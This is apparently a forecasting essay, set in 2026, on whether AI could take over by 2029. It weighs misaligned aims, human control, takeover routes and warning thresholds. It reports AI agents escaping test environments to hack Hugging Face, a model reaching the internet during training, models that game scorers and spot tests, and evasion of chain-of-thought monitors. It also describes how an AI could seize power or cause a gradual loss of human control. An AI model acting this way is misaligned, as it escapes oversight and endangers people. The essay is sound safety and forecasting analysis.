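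Critics quoted by Mother Jones add that recent gains came with huge infusions of money and computing power, which may not continue. Christiano agrees that the present pace can't last indefinitely but sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years. Cotra said some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she called for far more and better evidence.

### If language models are the wrong design

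Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers fears of an unstoppable takeover overblown and worries more about centralized control of AI, according to TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State. His technical objection, which he has made for years, is that a system trained mostly to predict text does not acquire a good model of the physical world, and so cannot plan by working out what its actions would cause. In 2022 he proposed a different design, built around a learned model of the world.

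He has also argued that errors in language models compound. If each step of a task has a chance e of an unrecoverable error, the chance of finishing n steps correctly is (1 − e)^n. With a 0.1% error rate, a system gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time.

The weak point in LeCun's argument is the assumption that errors are unrecoverable. If a system makes an error on 0.1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of them, its effective error rate is 0.01%, and it finishes the same 1,000 steps 90% of the time. Time horizons of many hours suggest that current systems do repair a lot of their errors, at least in software, where failed tests reveal them. LeCun's argument is stronger for physical tasks, where feedback is slower and more expensive.

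Even if LeCun is right about the design, premise 1 could still hold. Language models only have to be good enough at research to help find whatever comes next, possibly including LeCun's own approach, even if they never become superintelligent themselves. His argument most weakens the case for a 2029 date if finding the new design requires the abilities that language models lack.

### Why an AI might have the wrong aims

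An AI's aims come from training rather than being written into its code. A company gives the model tasks, and a person, a program or another AI scores the results. Training then makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

Suppose a grader misjudges 2 answers in every 100. A model that always gives the correct answer scores 98. A model that gives whatever answer the grader will approve can score 100. The two behave identically on the other 98 tasks, but wherever they differ, training favours the second. Over many rounds it could produce a system that aims at approval rather than at the thing the developer wanted approval to represent. ("Aims at" here means only that the system reliably picks actions that lead there.)

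Christiano's diagnosis is similar. He says current methods produce models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He describes the available fixes as promising but partial. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped invent, "will probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

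A system that wants high scores has a reason to seek power, because power would let it control whatever produces the score and stop people from correcting it or turning it off. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face in July followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely. Those exceptions are large, because a system that can get a perfect score by breaking into one computer has little reason to take over a government.

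MIRI's case is more general and more pessimistic. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that if humanity built superintelligence with current methods and understanding, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, explain why in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare training to natural selection, which favoured humans who left more descendants yet produced people who use contraception. Similarly, they argue, training can select for good behaviour and still leave an AI with drives that lead it to behave differently once it has new options. They also stress that developers would get only one try with a system powerful enough to take over.

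The analogy supports the claim that aims can go wrong, but not the near-certainty in the book's title. Unlike natural selection, developers work to a plan, and they can test a model, look for unwanted behaviour and retrain it many times before it becomes dangerous.

The best evidence against premise 2 is that most current AI systems behave quite well most of the time. Erdil and Kokotajlo had an important disagreement about how much this tells us about much stronger systems. It is good evidence about systems that people can supervise, in situations similar to their training. But a system that could overpower its developers would be in a situation that no earlier system had faced, and a system that aimed at approval would also behave well under supervision.

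Erdil and Kokotajlo also discussed whether misalignment would itself slow recursive self-improvement. It could, because a company can't hand over its research to an AI that fakes results. But misalignment would cause this delay only if it spoiled the research. A company could still hand over its research to an AI that has other aims but does excellent research because excellent research scores well.

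Kaplan's comparison with aliens is weaker because nobody is building aliens, while several companies are trying to build superintelligence and have already caught their models misbehaving. He also calls the danger a "made-up risk" that comes mainly from films, but that origin doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

### Checking what an AI is aiming at

Developers could fix an AI's bad aims if they could detect them. The obvious way to detect them is to put the AI in a situation where it could do harm and watch what it does. Christiano said in one of the lectures that systems can recognise that they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). No company can run a realistic test of whether its AI would overthrow a government, because the test would have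 to give the AI a real chance to do it.

People will also understand less of what they are checking. Christiano expects that large parts of AI development will soon be "extremely hard" for humans to follow, so companies will need AI to review AI. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Cotra, says every major AI company's safety plan is to use powerful AI to work out how to make AI safe, and admits that this sounds circular.

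Using AI to check AI is circular, but it could still help. A company could use a weaker AI that it trusts to check a stronger one that it doesn't, or have several systems check each other. Shapira reports in *"Superintelligence.com" Founder's Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* that Craig Kaplan, who owns superintelligence.com, wants to build networks of AI systems that check each other's work faster than humans can think. Such checks work to the extent that the checkers make different mistakes. Copies of one model, or models trained in similar ways, may miss the same things or cooperate against the people relying on them.

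According to Patel's summary of his interview with Christiano (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. The combined odds could be higher, because companies would use several approaches at once. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of working and failed independently, at least one would work 78% of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, such as an AI clever enough to game any measure, the chance would stay near 40%. Christiano hopes that AI will find a solution during the intelligence explosion, which would leave people very little time to check it. His Alignment Research Center is working on a theoretical alternative, and he puts its chance of success closer to 10% than 50%.

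### From intelligence to power

To take over, an AI with bad aims that it kept secret would also have to win against humans. Christiano's second lecture covered advantages it might have in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Cotra expects AI systems that have been through the feedback loop to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict".

One objection is that an AI would depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so it would soon stop running if it got rid of them or lost their cooperation. Kokotajlo has replied that a superintelligence could convert existing factories, as governments did in wartime. Car factories could make robots, he argues, because they already handle similar parts. The superintelligence could control the first robots from a data centre or, until there were enough of them, coach unskilled workers through construction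 tasks by phone. Rodriguez adds that countries would be under enormous pressure to go along, because the first to build a robot economy would gain huge economic and military advantages.

Ford started building its wartime bomber plant at Willow Run in 1941 and, with the full support of the US government, reached its goal of one aircraft an hour in 1944. A build-up that took as long would have to start now to finish by 2029. A superintelligence might work faster, but it would have to exist first. A robot economy that could replace human workers by 2029 therefore requires both an early intelligence explosion and an industrial build-up well beyond wartime speed.

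That doesn't rule out a takeover by 2029, because an AI could take over while still relying on people to do the work, as dictators do. The AI would have to control enough weapons, money, information or people that nobody could organise against it, and could build its factories afterwards.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, carefully examines whether AI could use nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or deliberate changes to the climate to kill every human, which is a harder task than takeover. They could not describe a scenario in which it certainly would, but they could not rule one out. Humans are numerous, adaptable and spread out, so extinction would be extremely hard to bring about and would probably take long enough for people to respond. An AI would need to aim for extinction, have access to critical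 physical systems, be able to keep running without human maintenance, and be persuasive or deceptive enough to get help and avoid detection.

Only some of that applies to a takeover. An AI wouldn't need to reach isolated villages to take control, and it could leave humans to maintain its machines. RAND's study is therefore good evidence against quick extinction but much weaker evidence against humans losing control.

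### Would rival AI systems keep each other in check?

Prakash Narayanan calls AI a "multiplayer game". He argues that somebody has to pay for every data centre, that many companies and governments have their own systems, and that anyone who tries to seize everything makes enemies of the rest. He compares the story of a single runaway AI to a perpetual motion machine.

How well this works depends on how fast progress is. In Erdil's example, an explosion brings ten years of progress in six months, 20 times the normal pace. A company three months behind the leader would then be five years behind in ordinary progress, and its AI would offer little protection. At twice the normal pace, the same company would be only six months behind in ordinary progress, and it might still be able to defend its systems or expose what the leader's AI was doing.

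The rivals' systems also need to be on our side. If every company trains in a similar way, their systems may all have similar flaws. Christiano worries that China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion. A stolen copy would have the same aims as the original, so it wouldn't be an independent check. Even AI systems with different aims could find it worthwhile to cooperate against humans and divide the gains. Christiano also describes how an AI could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against each other.

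### Whether people would stop it in time

The fullest case for gradual correction is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that adoption takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations have to change how they work and regulators demand evidence. An AI would have to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusted it with important ones, so its faults should appear while it has little power. They also recommend protections that don't depend on the AI having good aims, such as monitoring it, limiting what it can access and making sure it can be shut off.

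This is persuasive for hospitals, banks and power grids, but less so for the companies that build AI. They are the first to use their own models, need nobody's permission to use them internally, and adopt them within days. Christiano argued in the interview that humans could have very little chance of controlling even a system trained entirely inside a data centre. The danger could develop while everyone outside these companies was still using older models.

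An AI that behaved well in minor roles to get more important ones would also defeat a test based on its record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this kind of deception is a reason to abandon ordinary safety methods. They may be right, but their argument works only if premise 3 is at least partly false.

Christiano gave several practical reasons why people might notice trouble and still not stop it. He told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to detect problems and respond. Security at the leading companies is weak, so a powerful model might leak or be stolen while a company delayed using it for safety reasons. Holding back would also put anyone who did so at a disadvantage to the people, companies and countries that did not. And an AI resisting a shutdown could obscure what was happening. If a government cut power to data centres, the public might think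 it was abusing its powers, or might blame tech companies. Gibbs quotes Christiano as saying that "it's going to be very unclear what is happening".

The last point is plausible, but it assumes an AI good enough at politics to shape events while hiding its own part in them. The others assume only that present conditions continue, and governments and companies could change those conditions within months. Premise 5 is the one that a forecast can help make false. If enough people believe the warning and act on it, the takeover may not happen, and afterwards it will be hard to tell whether they were right to believe it.

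### The slower route: handing over control step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes another way people could lose control, which requires neither a plot by an AI nor a sudden jump in capability. It starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over those roles, institutions need people less and are under less pressure to keep them content.

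Suppose a company's competitors let AI choose their suppliers. The company does the same, because its managers are slower and more expensive than AI. A few years later, AI also sets its prices, hires the remaining staff and negotiates with other companies' AI. The managers can still overrule it, but doing so costs money, and they no longer understand the business well enough to know when they should. Meanwhile, the government collects more of its revenue from AI companies and less from wages, so restricting AI would cut its own budget. Citizens who can no longer strike or withhold taxes also have less bargaining power.

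Each institution then makes it harder for the others to change course. Voters could insist on human control, but their information and the advice their politicians get might also come mainly from AI. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes something similar. It distinguishes a slow decline, in which society gets better at pursuing what it can measure but loses the ability to pursue what it values, from a sudden breakdown caused by systems that seek influence.

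The timing of a handover to AI depends on how fast organisations adopt it, not on when an AI research lab replaces its researchers. Suppose people can no longer in practice overrule AI on 2% of important decisions, and that share doubles every two years. It would reach half in about nine years, in early 2036. If it doubled every year, it would reach half in mid-2031. Nobody has measured this share, and half is an arbitrary threshold, but a completed handover by 2029 is unlikely even with very fast adoption.

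The point of no return could still come long before the process ends. People can easily insist on human staff in a government office while some humans still know the work, but not ten years after the last of them has left. No single event marks the change, so this route would be harder to notice than an attack.

A gradual handover also weakens some of the reassurance above. Competition between AI systems is a defence against a single AI seizing power, but it also drives the handover, because anyone who refuses to delegate falls behind. Slow adoption gives people time to correct mistakes, but this helps only if they use it. It is debatable whether the result counts as a takeover, since people agree to each step, but it does if they later want control back and can't get it. Erdil and Kokotajlo debated whether superintelligent AI would be more like our descendants or like invaders, and people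 who would welcome AI as descendants might not call the slow route a loss.

### Putting numbers on the premises

For the fast route, the five premises reduce to three factors:

P(takeover by 2029) = P(capability by 2029) × P(conflicting aims, given capability) × P(successful seizure, given both)

Premise 1 is the first factor, premise 2 is the second, and premises 3 to 5 together are the third. The figures below are illustrative.

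An alarmed forecaster who puts the factors at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 multiplies them to get 15%, while a sceptical one who puts them at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 gets 1.2%. The capability figures, 0.6 and 0.2, are close to those Kokotajlo and Erdil give for AI better than any human expert before 2029, but the other figures aren't theirs.

The alarmed forecaster's total is 12.5 times the sceptic's. That gap is the product of their differences on three factors: 3 times for capability, 2.5 times for conflicting aims and about 1.7 times for seizure. The table shows how the totals change if one of them adopts the other's figure for a single factor.

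| Factor adopted from the other | Sceptic's 1.2% becomes | Alarmed forecaster's 15% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability by 2029 | 3.6% | 5% |
| Conflicting aims | 3% | 6% |
| Successful seizure | 2% | 9% |

Capability affects the estimate most, though only slightly more than aims do. Most of the new evidence in November 2026 was about capability. A forecaster who accepted all of that evidence but was sceptical about the rest of the argument would still put the chance of takeover at 3.6%.

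The third factor combines three premises. A forecaster who puts it at 0.5 must give the premises about 79% each on average, and one who puts it at 0.3 must give them about 67%. Forecasters who are almost equally sure of each premise can therefore differ noticeably on the combined probability.

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is conditional on the ones before it. Many people instead judge each probability on its own, which gives the wrong answer when something affects all three, as the speed of progress does. In a fast intelligence explosion, capability arrives sooner, developers have less time to correct a system's aims, and rivals and governments less time to react.

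Suppose a fast world and a slow world are equally likely. In the fast world the three factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so the chance of takeover is 58%. In the slow world they are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, so the chance is 1.2%. The overall chance is the average of the two, about 29%. Averaging each factor across the two worlds first gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the alarmed forecaster's numbers, and multiplying those gives only 15%. That result is too low because it weights the two worlds equally for the second and third factors. If capability has arrived by 2029, we are probably in the fast world, so those factors should be 0.65 and about 0.75.

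Dependence can also lower the total. If misaligned systems cheat so often that companies can't trust them with research, or alarm governments enough to force a halt, then capability arrives late in the scenarios where the systems have the worst aims, and ignoring this would overestimate the risk. Which effect is stronger depends on whether dangerous flaws become apparent early.

The sceptic's 1.2% also applies only to 2029. If the capability factor rises from 0.2 to 0.5 by 2040 and nothing else changes, the total rises to 3%, not counting the slower route. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He and Kokotajlo agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that the world needs a plan even if Erdil's probabilities are right.

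## Incidents and warning thresholds: do warnings come in time?

People can stop a dangerous AI only if they find out about it early enough. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into or probed real organisations several times in 2026, and the dates show roughly how long developers take to notice. Both companies have also set thresholds meant to warn them when AI begins to transform AI research, and Anthropic said in November that it had met its own.

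### How long it took to notice

In July, OpenAI agents that were being tested on their hacking ability escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 had taken part in the break-in, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

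OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably done it.

At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites over the summer, the Associated Press reported. In September, an OpenAI model reached the live internet during training, which it should not have been able to do. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* gives the response times, and the Press Trust of India gives the date.

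| Incident | Began | Noticed | Contained | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | From 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI later in July |
| Claude models breach three organisations | April | By 30 July | — | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents probe US government sites | Summer | By 25 September | — | By 25 September |
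| OpenAI model in training reaches the internet | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | Before the training run finished | By 25 September |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to find out that its agents were behind it. For Anthropic's earliest breach, the gap could be three months or more. But a disclosure date gives only the latest time a company could have noticed, and Anthropic's staff may have known well before they told anyone. The same applies to the government sites.

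The delay was even longer in a case unrelated to hacking. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers (automatic filters for dangerous requests), according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap was serious enough to change Anthropic's assessment of one kind of chemical and biological risk.

### What the incidents are evidence of

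The 2026 incidents show that AI systems also attack real targets outside contrived experiments. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face without permission and without their developer's knowledge. Anthropic's cases are weaker evidence about models' aims, because people had set up the tests incorrectly.

None of this shows an AI trying to take power. METR concluded in August that the Hugging Face agents seemed mainly focused on how their test's scorer worked, which fits Christiano's account of models that pursue high scores.

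The incidents are also weak evidence about whether an AI could resist being shut down. OpenAI stopped the September training run, so that system did not prevent that. A more capable system might try to, and nobody has tested this outside a laboratory. The delay would still matter with a more dangerous system, because nine days without its developer knowing would give an AI that wanted to take control a considerable head start.

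### Faster alarms and their limits

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring. According to Business Today, probes check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns, other models review its reasoning and tool use, and AI investigators can review the full transcript and decide whether to alert a human.

To test this system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems. In July, that would have been plenty of time to stop them.

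The replay is encouraging, but it was an easy test. OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour when they notice a monitor. The monitors' usefulness also depends on how many false alarms the same settings would produce in an ordinary week, because staff stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. The September incident is better evidence because it happened live. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a model that reaches the internet from a supposedly offline training run is probably easier to spot than agents misbehaving in a test where they are expected to hack things.

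OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards for research, internal use and public release. Research jobs can now stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order, and monitors automatically halt a training job if the model reaches the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

By the September figures, noticing took up to 15 minutes and a human response another three, so the 35-second stop would have been about 3% of the total, and less if the time the person needed to decide were counted. In the Hugging Face attack, it would have been a negligible part of nine days. Making the off-switch faster would therefore achieve very little. The automatic halt is more useful because it removes the wait for a human, but it works only when the monitor detects the problem.

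The number of agents makes that recognition harder. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and sends people about 50 high-priority cases a week.

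Human reviewers saw a couple of hundred high-priority cases in a month with a billion decisions. People can't review many more than that at this scale, so the arrangement works only if the AI monitors pick the right cases.

OpenAI found that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. TheZvi, who quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. But he expects that reading the reasoning will soon be of little use in the cases that matter most.

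### Indicators of research automation

An incident is a warning that comes after something has gone wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes that companies and others track indicators that might show trouble while it is still building up. The indicators are meant to track how much research AI is doing, how fast AI is improving as a result, and whether people can still oversee the work.

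The table lists most of their indicators, with an obvious way in which each could mislead.

| Indicator | What it measures | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tests | How well AI does set research tasks | Companies, plus outside testers for released models | Good test results may not carry over to real projects |
| Randomised comparisons | How AI and people compare on research work in a controlled trial | Whoever runs the trial | Trials are slow, so the result may describe an outdated model |
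| Staff surveys | How much more productive staff think AI makes them | Companies | People misjudge their own productivity |
| High-stakes decisions | How far AI takes part in important research decisions | Companies | A human who approves everything still counts as the decision-maker |
| Researchers' time | How much of it goes to coding, reviewing and so on | Companies | More reviewing could mean more care or worse AI output |
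| Reviews of past oversight | How many AI errors got past human checks | Companies | It misses errors that nobody ever finds |
| Subversion incidents | How often AI works against its developers' controls | Companies | A fall could mean better behaviour or better hiding |
| Headcount | How many researchers a company employs | Companies, with outside estimates | A growing company can hire and automate at once |
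| Distribution of computing power | How much goes to each use | Companies, with outside estimates | Some research needs people more than chips |
| Capital share | How much research spending goes on equipment and computing rather than staff | Companies | Chip prices and salaries also change it |
| Permission lists | What AI may do inside the company | Companies | Permission to do something doesn't mean it happens often |

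Chan and colleagues don't expect any one indicator to be reliable, and suggest reading them together. For example, if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone.

They focus on the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 changes a week that need checking, and staff can check 500. A year later the agents produce 4,000, and better tools let the same staff check 1,000. Staff are checking twice as much, but the number of changes left unchecked each week has risen from 500 to 3,000. The gap could also shrink, because fewer changes may need checking if AI makes fewer mistakes. A company that reported only how much its staff had reviewed would appear to be improving in either case.

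Nearly all the data belong to the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the more sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. OpenAI goes further in one respect, arguing that the law should require AI companies to track and publicly report signs of recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic already publishes an index of this kind. It rates research work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI does the work entirely on its own. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction, with human oversight. Business Today reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and that AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work. No area of research had reached AL5.

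The rise from 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how much changed. If many tasks sit just below the line between two levels, a modest improvement in the model pushes them all over it. Anthropic also used AI to make the ratings, and acknowledges the problem with having AI evaluate work done by AI. Its figure for safety is even harder to interpret. About 6% of the computing power for AI research went to safety in one week in July, but one week's figure isn't enough to tell whether that share is rising or falling.

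### Anthropic's warning threshold

A company can collect these numbers and still put off deciding what they mean. A warning threshold is a level, fixed in advance, that should trigger safeguards or a pause. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote for itself.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the threshold for automated research. Anthropic can meet it in two ways. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for progress to double, so that the company makes two years of normal progress in one, subject to several conditions:

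- the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help
- it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling
- the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues

Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting such a doubling before it observes one. This is sensible, because measurements of past progress give late warnings. Suppose the pace doubles overnight and the company measures its average pace over the previous twelve months. After t months at the new pace, the measured acceleration is

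1 + t/12

If a company's pace of progress suddenly doubles, the average pace over the past year is 1.25x the old pace after three months, 1.5x after six months, and 2x only after a full year. By then the company has made as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Measuring over three months instead would detect the doubling much sooner, but it would be far less reliable because so few new models come out in that time.

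Anthropic's public position changed over a few months.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models up to 15 July, and says AI speeds up progress by less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | In the prospectus for its share sale, it warns that it may not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
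| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment and its review of the August report |
| 9 November | Anthropic says its new Claude Mythos 5.2 does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | In a second amendment to the prospectus, it says it has met the threshold |

The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible. As Zinner points out, Anthropic was assessing one model on the 9th, while on the 10th it based its statement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

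METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If the pace of progress had already doubled by 15 July, those 113 days brought as much progress as more than seven months at the old pace. However, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. METR also agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR's Ajeya Cotra read the same evidence in November and thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then, according to TheZvi.

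There was an earlier sign that Anthropic might miss this. In May, METR criticised the argument in Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". ai.rud.is reports that by August, models did so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability that the tests were no longer very informative. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before.

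Relying on expectations avoids the delay but makes the result almost impossible to check. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it had METR redact its forecasts, among other things. Two days after Anthropic made its determination public, it could be found in a document for investors, but Zinner found no announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

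When the threshold is reached, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search it for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans more ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' goals, and risk reports with outside review. None of these measures is a pause in AI development. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

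Anthropic completed at least one safety measure ahead of schedule. Its goal was to become as good at finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and a completion date of 6 October 2026. Finding jailbreaks helps against people who misuse a model to make weapons, but does much less about a model with bad aims of its own.

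### OpenAI's "High" rating

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework, which rates models as High or Critical in several kinds of dangerous capability. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, and TheZvi quotes the passage. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol fell short of that rating. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported both results.

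OpenAI called Astra its first externally released model at this level, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. OpenAI therefore crossed its threshold by 17 November at the latest.

The "High" threshold is lower than its name suggests. In the April 2025 version of the framework, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. This is why OpenAI asked its researchers whether they would rather work with the new model or with such an engineer. A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

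The formula from the section on company studies gives a rough comparison of the thresholds if researchers' work has a weight of one half. OpenAI's High threshold is equivalent to giving every researcher an assistant, which would at most double the labour and so make research about 1.4 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of research, which requires four times the labour. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a fivefold pace, which requires 25 times the labour. High is therefore lower than Anthropic's threshold, and Critical is far higher than either.

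OpenAI has released a model even after it reached a threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated an earlier Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, which means the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and released the model that month. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are both rated Critical for cybersecurity too.

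These ratings also depend on tests, which models are getting better at recognising. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than its predecessor. TheZvi argues that when a newer model gets the same alignment scores as an older one, we should assume alignment has got worse, because the tests have become less trustworthy. That argument goes a little far, since a model can notice a test and still behave normally in it, but it is a good reason to discount any threshold that relies on a model failing to do something dangerous.

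Outside assessors could help with that, and with the problem that each company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilot assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes work covering its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The assessors work inside the company, so they may see problems before a model comes out, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

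### A threshold that companies could share

Six days after that announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go beyond a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next token in a text.

A model's loss is the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it typically gives the correct next token, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to Exame, the loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Assuming natural logarithms, those losses correspond to probabilities of about 37% and 40%, respectively. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. He doesn't know what they would be, and he isn't proposing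 that range as the limit.

A model is unlikely to fake a bad perplexity score unprompted, whereas it might fake a bad score in a test of dangerous skills. But perplexity also has serious disadvantages. Companies use different data, so their figures aren't comparable unless they agree on a common text. Training after pretraining can also make a model much more capable without changing the perplexity measured in pretraining. Reasoning models improved this way, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a far stronger system. Pachocki accepts that companies would need to combine perplexity with other measures.

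### Will there be a warning shot?

Some people who think the warnings so far have been too weak expect a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm everybody but small enough to recover from. In *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares are pessimistic both about whether one would come before a takeover and about whether people would act on it.

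Some forecasters argue that an AI able to take over would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any visible disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a bioweapon, for instance, AI companies might say the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics. They also expect smaller warnings to arrive so gradually that each seems like old news.

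The opposite view follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI systems should show their faults while they have little power. If weaker systems make n attempts at something alarming before any of them can succeed, and people catch each attempt with probability d, then the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − d)^n

With ten attempts and a 30% chance of catching each, the chance of at least one warning is 97%. However, the formula assumes that AI systems try before they are ready. If they wait until they expect to win, n could be zero, and then the chance of a warning would be zero too. The disagreement is largely about whether early misaligned systems would be impulsive or strategic. The agents that attacked Hugging Face look impulsive, since they took a large risk of discovery to learn about a test score. This supports the optimists' view of systems at the 2026 level, but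 it is much weaker evidence about systems that understand their own situation better.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite COVID as a reason to doubt that people would act on a warning. Biosecurity experts had worried about laboratory leaks for years, and many researchers still consider a leak a possible cause of the pandemic. This did not lead to a ban on the riskiest virus research, most of which was continuing around the world as of August 2025. They also think engineers learn from accidents only when they understand their machines. NASA could work out what caused the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 and change the spacecraft, whereas an AI company retrains its model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. They described the response to warning signs up to 2025 as more or less "a collective shrug".

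### What people did after the 2026 incidents

Within a month of learning about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, in which it gave the attack and early evidence of Astra's hacking ability as its two reasons for strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI paused some training, expanded its monitoring and moved researchers into safety, where hours worked grew significantly faster after the incident.

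The reaction also spread beyond the company at fault. Dario Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown in September, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express. President Trump and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, ETV Bharat reports.

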